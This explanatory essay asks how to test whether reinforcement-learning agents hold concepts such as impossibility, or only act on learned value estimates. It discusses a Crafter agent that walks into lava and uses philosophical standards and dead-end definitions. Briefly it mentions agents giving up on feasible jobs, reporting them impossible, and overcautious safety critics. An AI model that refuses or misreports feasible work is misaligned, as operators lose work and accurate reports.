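# Telling concept possession from value-like behaviour in learned AI agents

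## Policies, value estimates and the question of concepts

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule assigns rewards or penalties, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Programs trained this way are usually called agents. They sometimes stop trying, for example by turning back from a blocked corridor, ignoring a prize, or ending a game early. People who watch them tend to describe this as they would a person's behaviour, saying that the agent has seen that the task is impossible or that there is no point in trying.

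Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) describe such a case in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*. They trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the video game Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond. It also gains 0.1 when its health rises and loses 0.1 when its health falls. After collecting nearly every available reward, the agent often walked into lava, which ends the game at once. They call states "depressed" when the agent's own prediction of future reward is below zero.

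"It sees no point in going on" is literally true of this agent only if something inside it represents the fact that nothing it can still do is worth doing, and that representation is what sends it into the lava. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained about researchers who assume claims of this kind by choosing a name. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a short web note, he describes a programmer who begs the question by calling the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He thought the programmer should call it "G0034" instead and see whether anyone can still be convinced that it understands. "Depressed" is the same sort of label, but Naderi and colleagues also calculate why entering the lava gives the agent a higher return, and that calculation doesn't depend on the label.

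### States, rewards and value

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard setup as a loop. At each step the agent observes as much of its environment's state as it can see (in Crafter, the nearby terrain, its inventory, and its health, food, water and energy) and takes an action. The environment then returns a new state and a numerical reward. The policy, written $\pi$, is the learned mapping from observations to actions. In modern agents it is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. An episode is one run from start to finish.

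Training aims to maximise the total of future rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task never ends, and it favours quick routes over slow ones. Murphy also interprets $\gamma = 0.99$ as assuming a 1 per cent chance, at every step, that the interaction stops.

The discounted total that a particular run brings in is its return. The value of a state is the *expected* return from there, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) pauses to keep the two apart. (Reward and value are also easy to mix up: Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts that confusion first in a list of practical pitfalls.) The formula is

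$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,r_{k+1}\Big]$$

where $r_1$ is the reward on the next step and $r_2$ the reward on the step after it. In words: start in state $s$ and follow the policy $\pi$. Count the next reward in full ($k=0$), multiply the one after it by $\gamma$, the one after that by $\gamma^2$, and so on. Add these up, and average over everything that chance might do. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at $k=15$ adds $0.99^{15} \approx 0.86$ to the sum.

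Now take the Crafter agent with full health and every achievement behind it. The only reward left is the one for regaining health, and to regain health the agent must first lose some. Suppose it loses a unit on the next step and gets it back ten steps later. Those two events are worth

$$-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10} \approx -0.1 + 0.0904 = -0.0096$$

Lava carries no penalty and ends the sum at 0. Zero is more than $-0.0096$, so an agent that maximises value enters the lava. Naderi and colleagues give the general form of this calculation, and no term in it represents pointlessness. A small change to the rewards would also reverse the agent's choice. If the designers had given it 0.01 for every step it survived, the same eleven steps would have been worth about $+0.095$, which is more than the 0 it gets from the lava.

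Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved something similar for an idealised agent that knows the probabilities of its environment exactly and always takes the action of highest value. They model death as the absence of any further observation or reward. An action that leads to certain death then has a value of exactly 0, because the sum multiplies every later reward by a probability of 0. If rewards are never negative, and some other action is worth more than nothing, the agent avoids death. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death. The authors point out that the agent needs no explicit representation of death for any of this. (Nobody could build this agent, since it is incomputable, and they warn that real ones may behave differently.)

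The Crafter agent might also have some representation of futility, but the lava walks give little reason to think so. Nearly two thirds of the episodes in which the agent never found a diamond also ended in lava, which counts against the idea because that reward was still uncollected. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the lava walks stopped. We would expect this from the arithmetic, but also from an agent that understood its situation perfectly well and faced a new penalty, so the experiment can't settle the question.

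Another difficulty is that a value is a single number, which doesn't record why it is low. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value is about 0.01 for a certain reward of 0.01 on the next step, a 1 per cent chance of a reward of 1 on the next step, or a certain reward of 1 that comes 458 steps after the next one. A person would describe these as a small reward, an unlikely one and a distant one.

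### Actor, critic and activations

Nobody can compute the expectation in the formula exactly for a game like Crafter, so a neural network learns to approximate it. This network is the critic, and its output is the value estimate. In this pairing the policy network goes by the name of actor. As *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) puts the division of labour, the actor selects actions, and the critic estimates their value and supplies an error signal that improves the actor. In its simplest form the signal is

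$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

that is, the reward just received, plus the discounted estimate for the new state $s'$, minus the estimate for the old one. A positive $\delta$ means that the step went better than the critic predicted, and training then makes that action more likely in that state. Put the lava in. The estimate beforehand is $-0.0096$, the reward is 0 and nothing follows, so $\delta = +0.0096$. Each such step nudges the policy a little further towards lava. (The Crafter agent learned by Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which combines these errors over many steps and limits how much it gains from moving the policy far in one update.)

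PPO uses the critic only during training. Murphy's pseudocode uses the critic's estimates to calculate how much better or worse each action did than expected, while the policy alone picks the actions. Removing the critic's output after training would not change how the agent plays. So "it entered the lava because it predicted a bad future" is, taken literally, a claim about how training shaped the policy. It leaves open whether the policy itself carries any such prediction.

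The answer may depend on how the actor and critic are connected. They often share most of one network and split only near the end. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared this arrangement with fully separate networks, using PPO agents trained on Procgen, a set of games whose levels a program generates. Separation raised the information about which training level the agent was in by 35 per cent in the critic's internal features, and lowered it by 20 per cent in the actor's. Information about value rose in both, by 41 and 37 per cent. A tester who finds something in a critic therefore has to check for it separately in the actor. The actor will also contain information about value, which complicates the search for anything else.

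Those internal features are activations, the numbers that the simple units in a neural network's layers output for a given input. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as "this box is stuck", from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. An intervention changes the activations directly while the network is running. If the behaviour then shifts as the researcher predicted, that is evidence that the altered activations help cause it.

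### Two senses of "value-like"

The phrase "value-like behaviour" covers both the technical meaning of "value" in reinforcement learning and the everyday one. In the technical sense, it is behaviour driven by estimates of return. An agent may turn left because it estimates a higher return for left, or because training with such estimates has made it tend to turn left. In the everyday sense, it is any behaviour that looks like a preference or an aversion, whatever its cause. A chatbot that reliably declines a certain kind of request shows value-like behaviour in the everyday sense, even if its developers trained it only to copy examples and never used a critic to estimate returns.

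Both senses belong together here because both compete with the same hypothesis, that the agent has a concept. Behaviour is merely value-like if value estimates, or trained preferences and aversions, explain all of it, and the agent has no separate representation of the abstraction in question. Concept possession asks for more, for instance a representation that the agent can reuse in new combinations and that plays a causal role in what it does. (Philosophers disagree about how much more.)

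### One act, three explanations

Suppose an agent crossing a maze towards a prize comes to a locked door and stops. Watching it stop doesn't show which of three explanations is right. The agent's value estimate may be low, because runs that reached a locked door seldom earned a reward in training, so the critic learned to assign low values to similar views and the policy learned to stop there. The agent may have a trained aversion, because the designers gave it a small penalty for bumping into doors and the policy now turns away from anything door-shaped. Or it may represent that nothing it can do from here leads to the prize, which is roughly what "impossible" means.

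Stopping at every dead end doesn't show whether an agent has the concept of a dead end, either. Garcin and colleagues describe an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compressed representation that still lets its actor act optimally has just two states, "accept" and "reject", and keeps nothing about what is wrong with a defective part. By the same reasoning, an actor could stop at every dead end with a final representation that amounts to "stop" and "go". Real networks probably don't compress that far, and sorting the cases correctly might require some representation of dead ends at an earlier layer, but the stopping alone doesn't show whether the network has one.

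Unlocking the door and leaving it wide open can help distinguish these explanations. An agent that had represented the route as blocked should go through if it can see that the route is now clear, while an agent with an aversion to doors will still turn away. What the agent with the low value estimate does depends on its training. If open doors appeared in training and led to prizes, the critic will have learned a higher value for them, and the policy will have learned to go through them.

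Another test replaces the locked door with a kind of obstacle that never blocked a route in training, such as a flooded passage, after giving the agent a chance to learn that it cannot cross water. Without that chance, even a perfect grasp of impossibility would not help. A representation of impossibility should carry over to the flooded passage. There is no particular reason to expect the same of a low value learned from the appearance of locked doors, and even less reason to expect it of an aversion to doors. Garcin and colleagues give an example of a narrow learned rule, in which the agent recognises level 1 by the three objects on the line and rejects the triangle in that level. An actor could score perfectly on its training levels with rules like that and fail on new ones.

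Testing is difficult mostly because value networks generalise too. A critic trained on enough walls, doors and rivers may well produce a low estimate at the flood, and for good reasons. If it does, this change of scene won't distinguish the critic from a concept.

The difference matters to anyone who relies on the agent. An agent that gave up out of aversion will stay idle after the obstacle is gone, while one whose low value estimates come only from familiar obstacles may keep trying to overcome an unfamiliar one. If an agent reports that a job cannot be done, its operator wants to know whether the report is based on the job itself or on its resemblance to jobs that went badly in training.

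### The order of work

A tester has decisions to make before touching the agent, and the later steps depend on them.

1. Choose a standard for having a concept and write it down. Without one, a tester can make almost any positive result count.
2. Define the target so that it differs from low value. This means finding cases where the goal is out of reach but the value estimate should be high, because other rewards remain, and cases where the goal is reachable but the estimate should be low.
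3. Test behaviour on those cases, and on obstacles that the agent did not meet in training.
4. If there is a critic, change one feature of its input at a time and record how the value estimate moves.
5. Train probes on the activations, and check whether value alone could account for their accuracy.
6. Intervene on whatever the probes found, and see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

The same sequence applies to language models and agents built on them, with two complications. They usually have no critic to examine, so the fourth step needs a substitute. They have also trained on a great deal of human writing about impossibility and can discuss it fluently, so what they say about a task is weak evidence unless the other steps support it.

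## What counts as having a concept

To test whether an agent has the concept of impossibility, a tester must first decide what counts as having it. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed many standards, and the same agent can pass one and fail another. When choosing a standard, it helps to ask whether an agent with only accurate value estimates would pass. If it would, the standard cannot distinguish having the concept from value-like behaviour.

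### Sorting, and noticing one's own mistakes

The least demanding standard treats a concept as an ability to tell things apart. Psychologists have long applied it to animals. In 1976 Richard Herrnstein and colleagues reported that pigeons trained with food to peck at photographs containing trees could also sort photographs they had never seen. By the same standard, an agent has the concept of impossibility if it stops in impossible situations and carries on in possible ones, including situations that are new to it. The test is easy to run and needs no theory of what goes on inside the agent. But an agent with accurate value estimates would pass wherever the impossible situations are also the ones that yield little reward.

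Colin Allen, a philosopher who works on animal minds, proposed a stricter version in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999). On his account, an animal has the concept of an X if it can tell some Xs from some non-Xs, can detect some of its own errors, and can learn to do better as a result. He reasoned that an animal can notice such an error only if it has some grasp of what an X is that doesn't depend on the appearance that misled it.

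Allen's standard is hard to apply to reinforcement learning because error correction there is almost automatic. The critic's error signal $\delta$ drives the correction without indicating what the error was about. A positive $\delta$ at a door could mean that the door was unlocked after all, or that the prize behind it was bigger than usual. A tester who adopts the standard therefore has to look for errors about the particular distinction, and should freeze the network's weights so that the training algorithm can't do the correcting.

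Suppose an agent with some memory stops at a door that looks locked, then watches another agent push it open. If it now goes through doors of that kind but still stops at bricked-up doorways, it seems to have corrected a classification. But it may only have raised the reward it predicts for that kind of door. Allen's standard is better than plain sorting, but applying it requires cases where the corrected classification and the revised value would lead to different actions.

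### Predicting well

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that all it takes for a system to have beliefs is that an observer can reliably predict a great deal of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The beliefs need not be written down inside the system. In an example he had used earlier, the designer of a chess program remarked that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was accurate and useful to an opponent, although nothing in the rival program explicitly represented that rule.

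This is how we attribute beliefs to one another, without looking at anyone's brain. It also lets a tester derive predictions from "the agent treats the goal as unreachable" and from "the agent has a low value estimate", and see which set is more accurate on new cases. For the Crafter agent's walks into lava, the predictions from the value estimate are more accurate.

Ned Block (1981) objected with the example of a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. An observer could predict its replies very well by treating it as intelligent, yet it only looks them up. A similar machine for mazes could use a table that lists every dead end. Anyone who thinks this machine lacks the concept of a dead end must think that inner workings matter. If Dennett is right, though, a tester whose two hypotheses predict equally well in every case has nothing left to discover,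 and probes and interventions are useful only to the extent that they improve prediction.

### Recombining

Gareth Evans set the best-known standard for having a concept in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). *Varieties of the Generality Constraint* (2011), by Clapp and Duhau, quotes his formulation that someone who can think that *a* is *F* "must have the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that *a* is *G*", for every property *G* of which they have a conception. By the same standard, having the concept *F* means being able to think that *b* is *F*, that *c* is *F*, and so on for everything the thinker can think about.

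Evans argued that having a thought means exercising several abilities at once. A person who can think that John is happy and that Harry is tired can also think that Harry is happy. This would be an extraordinary coincidence if each thought were a separate achievement. We would expect it if the person used one ability in every thought about Harry and another in every thought about being happy.

For impossibility, the rows should be goals, such as the prize, the exit and the charging point, because impossibility here means that the agent can't reach a goal from a given situation. The columns might be "near", "guarded" and "unreachable". A tester could train the agent on unreachable prizes and guarded exits, then present an unreachable exit.

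A value estimate alone trivially meets half of this requirement. A critic assigns a number to every state, so "unpromising" can be applied to every situation the agent can observe. Recombination is evidence of a concept of the unreachable only if the tester has included cases where just one of "unreachable" and "unpromising" applies.

Critics have mostly complained that Evans asks too much. He restricted the constraint to combinations that make sense, but Elisabeth Camp argued in 2004 that people understand "Julius Caesar is a prime number" well enough to know that it isn't true, so even that restriction is hard to justify. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for the strong version and defends a weaker one. Peter Carruthers went further in a 2009 chapter on invertebrate minds. He held that *some* recombination is enough, since a thought with even a few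 reusable parts already has the structure that matters, so he credited some invertebrates with concepts. But according to Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, he denied the concept of length to the Australian digger wasp, which uses its body to measure the sand towers it builds but doesn't combine length widely enough with anything else. By the same standard, an agent that registers "blocked" only when deciding whether to turn away from a door doesn't have the concept of being blocked.

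In *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), Camp added a different requirement, that a thinker be able to use a representation when nothing in front of it prompts it. Her argument starts from planning, because working out how to bring something about requires representing it while it is still absent. This suggests testing an agent on decisions it makes well before an obstacle comes into view, such as whether to turn down a corridor that ends in a flood around the corner.

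An agent can pass that test without representing the flood at all. In training, each state's estimated value depends on the estimate for the next state, so low values spread backwards and the agent can learn to avoid the corridor from those alone. In a better version, the agent is shown once, for instance on a map, that a place it has always got through before is now blocked. An agent may also have the concept but lack the memory to use it from a distance, so Camp's demand may be too strong as a condition for having a concept, as opposed to reasoning with one.

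### A learning agent and Evans's constraint

Ried and colleagues built a very simple agent that learns from rewards and asked whether it met the constraint. Its world contains 27 objects, which it perceives only as the numbers 1 to 27. Each object has a mass, a size and an electric charge, which the agent never perceives. Each property has three possible values. The agent can run six experiments, two for each property. For example, hitting an object and hanging it from a spring both depend on mass. Each experiment has three possible outcomes, and the agent earns a reward when it predicts the outcome correctly, which it would do a third of the time by guessing.

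The agent decides by a random walk through a network of nodes, which Ried and colleagues call clips. The walk starts at the clip for the object, passes through exactly one of nine intermediate clips, and ends at one of 18 predictions. The probability of stepping from clip $i$ to clip $j$ is

$$P(j\mid i)=\frac{h_{ij}}{\sum_k h_{ik}}$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the strength of the link. Every strength starts at 1, and a reward strengthens the links that the walk used. If one of nine links has grown to 9 while the others are still at 1, the agent takes it with probability $9/17$, or about 0.53.

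Nobody told the agent what the intermediate clips should stand for. After 5 million rounds, the researchers looked for sets of clips where each object linked strongly to exactly one clip in the set. The values of a property behave this way, since every object has exactly one mass, for example. In one agent, this search clearly picked out two sets of three clips. A separate analysis of which clips predicted which experiments found the same two sets and a third, giving one set for each hidden property. Across 20 agents, the second analysis found an average of 3.00 ± 0.32 hidden variables.

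They then trained agents with one pairing of object and experiment left out. Agents without the intermediate layer could only guess at that pairing, while agents with it were right 69 per cent of the time, plus or minus 25. Such an agent learns by hitting object 5 to link it to a clip that works like "heavy", and learns from other objects that this clip leads to a high reading on the spring. The walk from object 5 can then reach "high reading" even though no reward ever reinforced that combination.

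Ried and colleagues call the answer to Evans "at least partially positive". Each value applies to many objects, which gives the agent what they describe as moderate compositionality, close to what Carruthers asks for, and they concede that it falls short of the full constraint. It falls rather far short. Because each walk passes through only one intermediate clip, the agent can use "heavy" or "charged" in reaching a prediction but never the two together. The researchers also supplied exactly as many intermediate clips as there were values to represent. (They report that extra clips slow learning slightly and that too few seriously hinder it.)

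The experiment shows that learning from reward alone can produce reusable labels, so a tester can't dismiss an agent's behaviour as merely value-like just because rewards shaped it. Ried and colleagues also warn that if only one experiment had depended on mass, the intermediate clips would have been mere copies of that experiment's outcomes. Similarly, if unreachability affects only the decision whether to stop, a tester can't distinguish a representation of "unreachable" from one of "stop". The test environment should make unreachability affect several decisions, such as whether to fetch a key, whether to ask for help, and which prize to go for instead.

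### Drawing the right inferences

In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke proposed that a concept is defined by the condition a thinker must meet to possess it. To possess "and", a thinker must find it compelling, without needing any further reason, to infer "*A* and *B*" from *A* and *B* taken separately, and to infer each of them from "*A* and *B*". Sorting is therefore not enough, because someone who sorted sentences containing "and" perfectly but never concluded *A* from "*A* and *B*" would not know what the word meant.

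A possession condition for "impossible" would presumably also have two parts. The thinker infers "this goal is impossible" from "nothing I can do from here achieves this goal", and then infers "this plan will fail" for any plan to achieve it, including plans it has never tried. The second inference makes a good test of possession. The tester lets the agent establish that a room is sealed, then offers it an unfamiliar tool or a shortcut that leads to the same sealed wall, and checks whether it declines without trying it.

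Timothy Williamson objected that no particular inference seems to be required for having a concept. The logician Vann McGee published counterexamples to one of the most basic rules for "if", and nobody thinks he failed to understand the word. People also press the button of a lift they know is out of order. A single failure to draw an expected inference is therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks the concept, though it would be hard to argue that an agent that never drew it has the concept.

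### Fodor's conditions as unit tests

Jerry Fodor's standard, from *Concepts* (1998), is about representations and what they do. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) quotes his five conditions. Concepts function as mental causes and effects, and they apply to things in the world. They are parts of thoughts and of other concepts, so a thought gets its content from its parts. Quite a lot of them are learned. They are also public, so two people can have literally the same concept.

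The best argument for the condition about parts is that other candidates don't combine properly. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) repeats Fodor's example that a typical brown thing and a typical cow don't add up to a typical brown cow. Value estimates have the same defect, since no rule gives the value of a prize behind a locked door from the values of the locked door and the prize. Fodor also argued, notoriously, that almost every concept with its own word, even CARBURETOR, is innate, because a learner would already need the concept to frame the hypothesis that it then confirms. A tester can use his conditions without accepting that conclusion.

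Lovering and Pavlick turned the conditions into unit tests, which programmers use to check that one part of a program behaves as specified. They used 18 classes of simple images with nonsense names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and a smooth or fuzzy outline. For example, "dax" meant smooth ovals arranged horizontally. They tested five image networks, three already trained on large collections of photographs and two trained only on these images. They left out the condition about learning, since nobody doubts that networks learn.

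Their test of grounding, which covers Fodor's second and fifth conditions, changes one feature of an image, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the label changes as it should. The networks were correct about 98 per cent of the time. In a harder version, nearly all the training images in each class shared a colour. When 99 per cent did, the pretrained networks still correctly labelled 75 per cent of images whose colour no longer matched their class (chance was 5.6 per cent).

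Two tests address the condition about parts. In the first, a probe learned to detect a feature such as "vertical" from some classes and was then tested on classes it had not seen. It scored about 75 per cent when trained on a single class for each feature, and higher when trained on many. In the second, the researchers erased information about one feature, such as layout, from the network's output. Probes could then no longer detect layout but could mostly still detect shape and outline, as they should if the parts are separable.

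All five networks failed the test of causal role. After the researchers erased layout, the classifier that assigned the labels still distinguished layouts far better than chance, so it was evidently using something other than what the probes had found. Perhaps the networks represented "dax" as a whole as well as its parts, and the classifier used only the whole. Or perhaps the erasure was incomplete, since the method removes only information that a linear classifier can extract, and the researchers applied it only to the final output. Lovering and Pavlick say they can't tell whether the flaw is in the representation or the tool. Another limitation for anyone who studies agents is that the "behaviour" came from a classifier the researchers had added, whereas an agent has behaviour of its own to disrupt.

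The tests carry over directly to impossibility. Removing a bridge from an otherwise unchanged scene should change what the agent does. A detector for "unreachable" trained on floods should also work on locked doors. Erasing "unreachable" should leave "far" and "guarded" intact and make the agent set off down the blocked route. Later work on game-playing agents has applied better tools to this last check. A value estimate alone could pass the causal test, so that test is useful only alongside the others.

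Lovering and Pavlick note that a program that plainly uses symbols could also be misled when nearly every "dax" in training is red, so being misled by such a correlation doesn't show that symbols are absent. They also report that when 150 people sorted the same images, their majority answer was correct only 63 per cent of the time, partly because clean and fuzzy outlines are hard to tell apart. Similarly, an agent that walks into a locked door may just have failed to see the lock.

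### Possession by degrees

Rule and Piantadosi reject the assumption, shared by most of these standards, that an agent either has a concept or doesn't. They define

$$\text{degree of possession of } c = T(c) - R(c)$$

where $T(c)$ is the total information, in bits, that it takes to specify the concept, and $R(c)$ is the information that a learner still has to extract from its environment in order to represent it. The difference is what the learner supplies for itself.

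Rule and Piantadosi illustrate this with a family of word processors and the text of *The Hobbit*, which takes about 587,000 bits to specify. A plain word processor needs nearly all of that from the typist and so hardly possesses the text. One with a button that prints the whole book possesses almost all of it. With 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter, the user has to supply only the order, which takes $\log_2 19! \approx 57$ bits. For a version with a button for each of 4,850 sentences, they give 36,316 bits and a degree of possession of 94 per cent. They seem to have used the natural logarithm here. In base 2, which they use for the chapters, the figures are about 52,400 bits and 91 per cent, which doesn't affect their argument.

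$R(c)$ can also exceed $T(c)$, when the learner's existing assumptions hinder learning. Rule and Piantadosi call this anti-possession, and suggest that people who think in terms of Newtonian space and time may be in this state with regard to relativity. An agent whose training rewarded it for persisting at everything might likewise need more evidence to learn the concept of impossibility than an untrained network would.

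Nobody knows $T$ for the concept of impossibility, but we can compare two agents without it, because subtracting one agent's degree of possession from the other's cancels $T$ and leaves the difference between their $R$ values. A tester could give both agents a new task in which reachability matters and measure how much evidence each needs before it responds correctly. If one agent needs 3 yes-or-no answers and the other needs 12, and each answer provides one bit, the first agent is 9 bits ahead.

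The measure's weakness is that it can mistake anything that speeds up learning for having the concept. An agent might need only 3 answers because it has the concept, because it learns everything quickly, or because a good critic has already sorted most of the cases. A control task of similar difficulty but unrelated to reachability would show whether the agent learns everything quickly, but not whether the critic had helped.

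### The dispute over systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks were the wrong kind of system to explain thought. Anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can understand "Mary saw John". They called this systematicity. A system that stores the sentence as a relation with two slots can represent both sentences by swapping the names. A neural network may represent each sentence as an unstructured whole, in which case its ability to handle one gives no reason to expect that it can handle the other. For a maze agent, the equivalent pair is "the box blocks the door" and "the door blocks the box".

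Experiments at first favoured Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *Generalization without systematicity*, Baroni and Lake found that recurrent networks coped with new commands that differed only slightly from their training, but failed badly when they had to combine known parts systematically. In a later paper, *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) claimed to "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge" by training a network specifically for compositional skills. They gave it many small invented languages, where some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations on them. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "repeat the last thing three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. Each input contained a few examples from one language and a new string to interpret.

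In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the version of this network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic, using strings very similar to the ones it had passed. Of 100 random strings, it got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours and 25 right under none. It could interpret "B surround B after B thrice", but when they changed the first B to A, it was correct in only 46 per cent of cases, or 70 per cent if one also accepts a different grouping of the words. Accuracy on the changed string also depended on which colour the examples had shown only in isolation, ranging from 16 per cent for yellow to 62 per cent for green. The network had learned operations that repeat something two to eight times, but it could not learn to repeat something once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new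 network without any operations of length four, it did not reliably handle operations of that length.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also reports failures of composition in Lake and Baroni's approach. But Goodale and Mascarenhas raise a deeper objection, which better scores would not answer. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why minds that can think one of these thoughts can always think the other. They never denied that a network could behave systematically. In a language with only four sentences, a list of all four would produce perfectly systematic behaviour, but it would not explain why no mind ever has just three of them.

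*Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024) argues instead that networks can acquire such skills when training provides the right incentives and enough practice. The failures of one small network don't refute this claim about what training can achieve. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that current networks of generic design neither behave systematically nor explain systematicity, which goes well beyond the network they tested. They also didn't test people on their new strings, though they strongly suspect that people would do better.

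Another reply is that the standard is too strict. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reviewed evidence that networks generalise in subtle, grammar-dependent ways without relying on systematic rules. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) adds that natural language is not strictly systematic either, so a network can fall short of strict systematicity and still capture much of language. This seems right about language, which is full of idioms and half-regular patterns. It is less persuasive about the concept of impossibility, because whether any route leads to the prize doesn't depend on whether the door is yellow. An agent whose judgement did depend on the door's colour would be making a mistake.

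Testing a single agent can't settle what explains systematicity in minds generally, but the experiments do show how to look for gaps. If the training dead ends range from two to eight steps deep, the tester should leave out those of depth four, then test the agent on depths one, four and nine.

### Choosing a standard

The most workable criterion for having the concept of impossibility combines Carruthers's demand for some recombination with Fodor's demand for a causal role. The agent must apply the same representation to combinations of goals and obstacles that were absent from training, and altering that representation must change what the agent does. Both requirements are needed, because a lookup table can meet the first by covering every combination and a value estimate can meet the second by causing behaviour. A general-purpose estimate of low value would still meet both unless the test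 cases separate "unreachable" from "unpromising". Meeting Evans's full constraint would be stronger evidence, but failing it would not show much about whether an agent has the concept, as people may fail it too.

| Standard | What it demands of an agent | What would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Stops in impossible situations and continues in possible ones, including new ones | Stopping only at obstacles familiar from training |
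| Allen | Also detects some of its own sorting errors and sorts better as a result | Still avoiding a kind of door after seeing that it opens |
| Dennett | Behaves in ways that "it takes the goal to be impossible" predicts better than rival descriptions do | Behaviour that value estimates predict better |
| Evans | Can treat any goal it represents as unreachable, and apply every other property it represents to that goal | Treating prizes as unreachable but never exits |
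| Carruthers | Combines "unreachable" with at least some other goals and properties | Using "blocked" for one decision at one kind of door |
| Camp | Uses the representation when no obstacle is in view | Ignoring a blockage shown on a map until it comes into sight |
| Peacocke | Concludes from "this goal is impossible" that any given plan for it will fail | Trying each new tool on a wall it has established to be sealed |
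| Fodor, as tested by Lovering and Pavlick | Has a separable representation that responds to the right features, recurs across contexts and drives behaviour | Behaving exactly as before once "unreachable" has gone from its activations |
| Graded possession (Rule and Piantadosi) | Needs little further information to represent impossibility in a new task | No outright failure, only a low or negative score |
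| Fodor and Pylyshyn | Handles "the door blocks the box" if it handles "the box blocks the door", because of how it represents both | Handling one and not the other, or handling both from a list |

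## Separating impossible and futile from merely low in value

To find cases where only "unreachable" or only "unpromising" applies, a tester needs exact definitions of impossibility and futility. Both are defined by the probability of an outcome, without reference to reward. Value combines that probability with the size of the rewards and how long they take to arrive.

### Impossible for whom?

For a given goal, let $P^{\pi}(s)$ be the probability that an agent starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ ever reaches it. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, take the highest such probability over all policies,

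$$P^{*}(s)=\max_{\pi}P^{\pi}(s)$$

and define a dead end as a state where $P^{*}(s)=0$. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and chance.) From a dead end the goal is impossible, which is stronger than very unlikely. An agent facing a four-digit lock without the code has 1 chance in 10,000 on its first guess, so the lock doesn't make the goal impossible.

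If the world has finitely many states, $P^{*}(s)$ is above zero exactly when some chain of possible transitions leads from $s$ to the goal. A tester can therefore find every dead end by working backwards. The tester marks the goal, then repeatedly marks any state from which some action might lead to a marked state, until no more can be marked. The unmarked states are the dead ends. This search requires knowing only which transitions have probability above zero, while value also depends on the size of those probabilities, the rewards, the discount factor and the length of the route.

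The definition depends on what the agent can do. A door with a handle may be a dead end for a robot without an arm. If an episode ends after 500 steps, a goal 600 steps away is also impossible, so the state must include the time remaining.

It also matters whether a goal is unreachable under every policy or only under the agent's current one. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) calls a state a dead end *for* $\pi$ if $\pi$ has no chance of reaching the goal from there, and simply a dead end if no policy has any chance. If a robot falls off a narrow beam every time it tries to cross, but a better policy would get it across, the far side is unreachable under its current policy but not impossible to reach. The usual kind of critic estimates returns under the agent's own policy, so at best it tracks what is unreachable under that policy.

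Bontrager and Togelius (2020) used this deliberately in *Learning to Generate Levels From Nothing*. Their agent played levels of a dungeon game for an undiscounted reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If every level ends in a win or a loss, a level's value is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the agent's own chance of winning. A second network designed levels with an estimated value of 0, which means an even chance of winning. "Playable" here means playable by this agent at its current stage of training, and more levels become playable as the agent improves. More training should likewise get the robot over the beam, but no amount of training will get anyone into a sealed room.

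Confusing futile states with merely low-value ones can make an agent too cautious. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) shows that a safety critic that estimates risk under the current task policy may classify safe states as dead ends, especially states the agent has hardly explored. The remedy is to estimate risk under the best available recovery policy instead.

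Success can be likely even when nobody can guarantee it. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods on a toy problem in which random disturbances change a single number. One method assumes the worst disturbance at every step and classes every state outside the target as a failure. The other estimates the probability of success under ordinary random disturbances and finds that success is likely from many states.

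### Futile, for better or worse

Futility means that the agent's choices make no difference to the outcome. The definition comes from experiments in which the psychologists Steven Maier and Martin Seligman gave animals electric shocks that they could not stop. As *From helplessness to controllability* explains, Maier and Seligman compared the probability of an outcome if the animal acts with its probability if the animal doesn't. When the two differ, the animal has some control. When they are equal for every action, it has none:

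$$P(o\mid s,a)=P(o\mid s,a')\quad\text{for all actions } a,a'$$

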